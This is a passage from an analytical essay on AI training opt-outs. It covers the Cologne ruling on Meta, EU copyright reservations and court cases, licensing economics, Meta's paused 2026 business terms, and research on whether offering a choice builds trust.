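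The court thought the effect on individuals was small partly because a detail that appears only once will probably get lost in the training data. The memorization experiments mostly support this, but for the same reason, one person's opt-out has almost no effect on the model. Meta could argue that it needed everyone's posts together, while the court found that using any one person's posts did little harm.

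The consumer group also made two arguments that could have forced Meta to ask for consent. One relied on Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans the use of sensitive data, such as details about health or religion, with a few exceptions. The judges were sure that the training data contained such details. They held that users who post publicly about themselves fall under the exception for information people have made public themselves. The exception doesn't apply when someone posts about another person's illness, but the judges, borrowing from a ruling on search engines, thought the ban takes effect only once that person asks Meta to remove the information. In effect, they turned the ban into an opt-out for people who may not know that the post exists.

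The other argument relied on the Digital Markets Act, under which the largest platforms need consent to combine a person's data from different services. The judges held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set isn't "combining" them, because Meta doesn't link a person's accounts on the two services. They acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree.

This was a summary ruling, reached in less than two weeks. heise's *Urgent decision* explains that it is final, but that the parties can still bring a full case. The judges were also unsure about sensitive data, as heise's *Cologne ruling* reports, and said that a court hearing the full case should consider asking the Court of Justice. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch has since published a critical analysis of the German cases, which, according to FAU's *Blogged* (2025), raise serious worries. (FAU is the University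 of Erlangen-Nuremberg.)

noyb argues that Meta should have asked for consent, and that the 27% of German users who hadn't heard of the plans can't have expected them. The Cologne judges asked what a reasonable user had to expect after a public announcement, so a survey can't settle that question. But noyb's figure weakens the ruling on older posts. The judges allowed their use because users could object, and people who have never heard of the plans can't object. The judges didn't have this evidence, since noyb published the survey in August, after the ruling.

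noyb has also estimated what losing could cost Meta. At €500 for each of 274 million EU users, damages would come to about €137 billion. The €500 is noyb's assumption, but even a hundredth of that total would be more than €1 billion. Losing a few per cent of users' posts costs Meta very little by comparison, so an opt-out can be a good bargain for a developer even if it leaves the model unchanged.

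### Legal cover under copyright law

Copyright protects works whether or not they contain personal data. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use in an appropriate manner. For works published online, Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means as an example. These reservations have legal force in the EU, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and complying with them.

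How an opt-out is written can decide a court case. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, the nonprofit behind the LAION-5B image collection. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* describes how LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency to compare it with its text description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court held that the mining exception covered LAION's copy and that the agency's wording wasn't machine-readable. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the lower court had taken a different view of such wording.

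Few websites put a refusal in their terms pages. Lawenda estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites in the five countries did so. In Germany, counting refusals that appear only in terms pages would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs. But the ruling suggests that these refusals may have no effect on what a developer can lawfully copy, because they are addressed to people.

In November 2025 a Munich court limited the exception in another way when it ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the published summary of the ruling (LG München I, 2025), the exception covers copying works into a training dataset but not the training itself, and a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it, even if only as parameters. On this view, a developer that respects every opt-out can still infringe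 copyright if its model memorizes a song whose writer never opted out. The Bavarian legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) lists an appeal but no decision date.

An adviser to the Court of Justice has also suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the court agrees, developers will need to control what their models output as well as what they train on.

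An opt-out rule can help or harm creators, depending on the law it replaces:

| Place | If the rightholder does nothing | If the rightholder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining | Developers need permission, if the refusal is in a valid form |
| UK | Developers who copy works there generally need permission, except for non-commercial research | Nothing changes |
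| US | Developers may generally collect public web pages, and courts decide whether copying them for training is fair use | Developers can choose whether to comply |

The UK government proposed an EU-style copyright exception for AI training with an opt-out, which would have removed an existing protection from creators who didn't opt out. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John opposed it. On 18 March 2026 the government announced that this was no longer its preferred option. It still hadn't chosen a replacement by October, when the chair of the culture committee sent a letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), asking which minister was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that Australia is considering a similar exemption.

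In *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, Castro (2026), who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes making legal protection explicit in the US through a "safe harbor" for developers who respect machine-readable opt-outs and filter out sensitive personal information. This would give American developers a reason to comply that they don't have now.

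Castro also warns that strict rules on public data could push AI development to more permissive countries, and notes that American organisations produced 40 notable models in a year while EU organisations produced 3. That gap could have many other causes, including investment and computing power. Respecting websites' refusals has done little harm to models in the experiments so far, and a recital to the AI Act extends the duty to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Castro's warning is more plausible for rules that would require consent for all personal data on the web.

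### Respecting a person's choice

Some people opt out of AI training because they don't want to take part, whether or not their refusal changes the model. A woman might turn down a role in an advertisement for the same reason, knowing that the company will find someone else. An opt-out made for this reason fails only if the developer uses the person's text anyway or the decision wasn't really theirs, so an unchanged model doesn't show that it failed.

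European law recognises this kind of interest. The Cologne judges accepted that AI training interferes with people's right to decide how others use their data, even if their posts are already public and they suffer no social or professional harm. But the judges gave this interference less weight than Meta's interest in training.

It is often unclear whose choice an opt-out expresses. As Lawenda found, a hosting company may set the signal, and the website's owner often doesn't hold the rights to what other people publish there. Children have even less say. The Cologne judges noted that parents, schools and clubs may post children's photos, which can end up in the training data even though Meta tries to exclude minors.

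Developers could also ignore refusals on the grounds that someone else made them for the user. Lawenda compares site signals with earlier machine-readable preferences, such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track users across the web. Research on those earlier signals suggests they work only if recipients accept them as the user's own choice. A hosting company that refuses on behalf of thousands of customers removes a lot of text, but a developer could argue that none of those customers made the choice.

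Campaigners such as noyb want companies to ask people before training on their data. The usual objection is that developers can't reach everyone. That is true of the open web, where a corpus may contain text from hundreds of millions of people, many of them anonymous, but the objection is much weaker for platforms. Meta sent its European users several notifications each and could have included a yes-or-no question. Its main difficulty would have been getting people to agree, since only 7% of the German users in noyb's survey were in favour.

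Meta defends not asking for consent by arguing that Europeans benefit if models learn their dialects, humour and local knowledge. A model trained only on the posts of a self-selected 7% would probably learn these less well. Whether this justifies an opt-out rule depends on whether people owe a contribution to a private company's product that may help them. The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's purpose was mainly commercial but still ruled in its favour.

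Some legal scholars think both sides give individual choice too much importance. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that data is valuable mainly because it reveals things about groups, so one person's decision affects many others. This argument fits AI training well, because friends' posts still expose people who opt out, and data from those who stay in helps build models that can make guesses about those who refused. Viljoen proposes letting democratic institutions decide which uses of data are acceptable.

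But a collective decision can override people who object. Nordic copyright law offers a compromise called extended collective licensing. An organisation that represents many rightholders in a field negotiates one licence, which also covers non-members, though they can usually withdraw their own works. For AI training, this would still be an opt-out system, but people who did nothing would receive the terms and payment the organisation negotiated. The system requires an organisation that represents the field, which people who post on forums lack, although novelists have one in many countries.

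### Bargaining power and licensing

Many creators don't object to AI training as long as developers ask and pay. Phelan's British petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for consent, licences and fair payment, and for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they train on. It had just over 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review.

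Disclosure of training data matters because a creator can't charge for a use that nobody can prove. The European Commission has asked some developers for details of their training material, according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

A creator who opts out can still sell permission to train on their work, but its price depends on how many others opt out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer would pay $10 million for the archives of 100 newspapers. Under an opt-out rule, 20 of them refuse and the developer takes the other 80 for free. If only 5% of the useful material is unique to the 20, they can ask for about $500,000 between them, or $25,000 each. Under an opt-in rule, all 100 could negotiate together for up to $10 million, or $100,000 each. Creators who want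 payment therefore have reason to prefer opt-in.

Licensing deals suggest that organised content owners can use a refusal to get paid. The New York Times, which blocks AI crawlers and has sued OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to license its journalism to Amazon for training and other uses. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year. The share paid for training text can't be determined, because the deal also lets Amazon show article summaries in its products and removes the risk of another lawsuit.

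Authors have also won payment without using opt-outs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The amount reflected the legal risk of piracy, and the authors didn't have to show that their books had improved the model.

Payments usually go to whoever controls access, as when Reddit sells its users' posts. Castro describes a system that the network company Cloudflare is experimenting with, which might help smaller sites. A site answers an AI crawler with the web's "Payment Required" code, and the crawler could then buy a licence automatically. The money would still go to the site's owner rather than the people who wrote the posts.

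The shared training signal announced in October 2026 may give publishers less bargaining power than it seems to. Cooper points out that the signal has no equivalent setting for search, even though Google and Microsoft, which run nearly all web search, both support it. Publishers mainly want to appear in search results without letting AI answers use their text, and Cooper thinks the industry's attention has moved from training to these later uses. A publisher that can refuse only training is therefore withholding something developers may now want less.

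Writing for a project of the technology trade association CCIA, Wham (2026) argues in *Copyright & AI* that the European Commission would make AI development harder and more expensive if it required developers to support ineffective opt-out mechanisms. Wham would rather wait for international standards. Developers do need one format they can process, but standards bodies work slowly, and in the meantime developers can keep collecting text from sites that state no preference.

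### When Meta tried to write its own permission

Meta's business terms of October 2026 are a good test of the claim that refusals are merely symbolic. They would have let Meta collect and use content from any website linked to a business account on its platforms. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, gives most of the timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
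| 15 October | Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported the terms, due to start on 30 October |
| 16 October | Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products" |
| 23 October | Meta postponed the terms to 20 November |
| 28 October | An Oslo court suspended the terms at the request of 180 Norwegian media companies, and Meta promised to consult publishers |
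| 30 October | The UK's competition authority opened an investigation |
| 5 November | Meta paused the terms indefinitely |

A Brazilian court also blocked the terms, and two US senators, a Democrat and a Republican, asked Meta to withdraw them. Critics read the terms as applying to every business customer, including those that object to scraping. A newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in its robots.txt file could have lost that protection by keeping a Facebook page. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) reported legal experts' warning that the terms could undermine publishers' licensing deals. The US trade group News/Media Alliance (2026) called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal".

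Meta disputes this reading. Its spokesman said the purpose was to get accurate information about products for sale on other websites, not to scrape news, and that Meta's use of crawlers wasn't changing. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that Meta had implicitly admitted it needed permission to use creative works. That doesn't quite follow, because companies that don't think they need permission often ask for it anyway to avoid lawsuits.

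The publishers' objections led Meta to rewrite the terms within a day and abandon its start date within three weeks. But the publishers won on competition law, not by opting out. The Norwegian court accepted that Meta dominates its market and that the terms were unreasonable. Mediebedriftene's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) also describes a collective action by the whole industry, and the association's members account for about 97% of Norwegian newspaper circulation.

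Their demands suggest they think an opt-out is worth little without such backing. They want Meta to respect refusals of scraping, to use journalism in AI products only under separate, paid agreements, and not to make publishers who refuse the terms less visible on its platforms. The last demand matters because a publisher that depends on Facebook for readers can't refuse freely if refusing means losing those readers.

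Meta paused the terms without withdrawing them, so the outcome is still open, and there is no evidence that any model changed as a result. Ordinary users gained nothing, because Meta can still train on their public posts. They have no trade association, and no market that a competition authority would defend for them.

### Public trust

An opt-out might also make people trust a developer more or see its training as fairer. noyb surveyed users about what they wanted and what they had heard, so its results don't measure trust or perceived fairness. Older experiments on fairness and privacy suggest that giving people a choice can reassure them even if the choice changes nothing.

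In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people find a procedure fairer when they can give an opinion, even if it can't change the outcome. An experimenter set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it was final, and others not at all. Those who spoke after the decision rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand. Opting out when it won't change the model is a little like speaking after the decision.

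A similar effect appeared on Facebook itself. In *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (2014), Catherine Tucker studied a nonprofit's advertising campaign that was running when Facebook gave users more control over their personal information. Afterwards, users were about twice as likely to click on ads that openly used personal details, while clicks on other ads didn't change in the same way. How advertisers chose whom to target had not changed. The study measured behaviour rather than opinion, but it covered only one campaign.

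Control can also make people less careful. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013) that people who felt more in control of how their information was published revealed more sensitive details, even when strangers were more likely to see those details. If AI opt-outs work the same way, someone who has switched off training may tell a chatbot more about her health, although the company still stores her chats. None of the paper's three experiments involved AI training, so any effect of AI opt-outs could be quite different in size.

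A promised opt-out can also reassure people for a while. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video and let creators say whether OpenAI could train on them. It was due by 2025. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*, which quotes reporting by TechCrunch, notes that the tool hadn't appeared seven months after the announcement. One former employee didn't remember anyone working on it. Creators couldn't use the tool during those months, so this opt-out was symbolic. A company that breaks such a promise will probably lose trust eventually, particularly among the people who had planned to opt out.

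A developer or an independent researcher could test the effect on trust directly by randomly giving chatbot users no choice about training, an opt-out in the settings, or a question about training that they have to answer. Half of each group would also read a short, accurate explanation that one person's chats hardly change the model. A month later, the users would rate how fair the company is and how much they trust it, and the researchers would check whether they had shared more sensitive information.

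A study needs about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 across the six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation). Testing whether the explanation cancels an equally small gain in trust takes about twice as many people. If the explanation cancels the gain, the opt-out had reassured people only because they overestimated its effect. If trust stays higher among people who know the model will hardly change, they value having the choice for its own sake.
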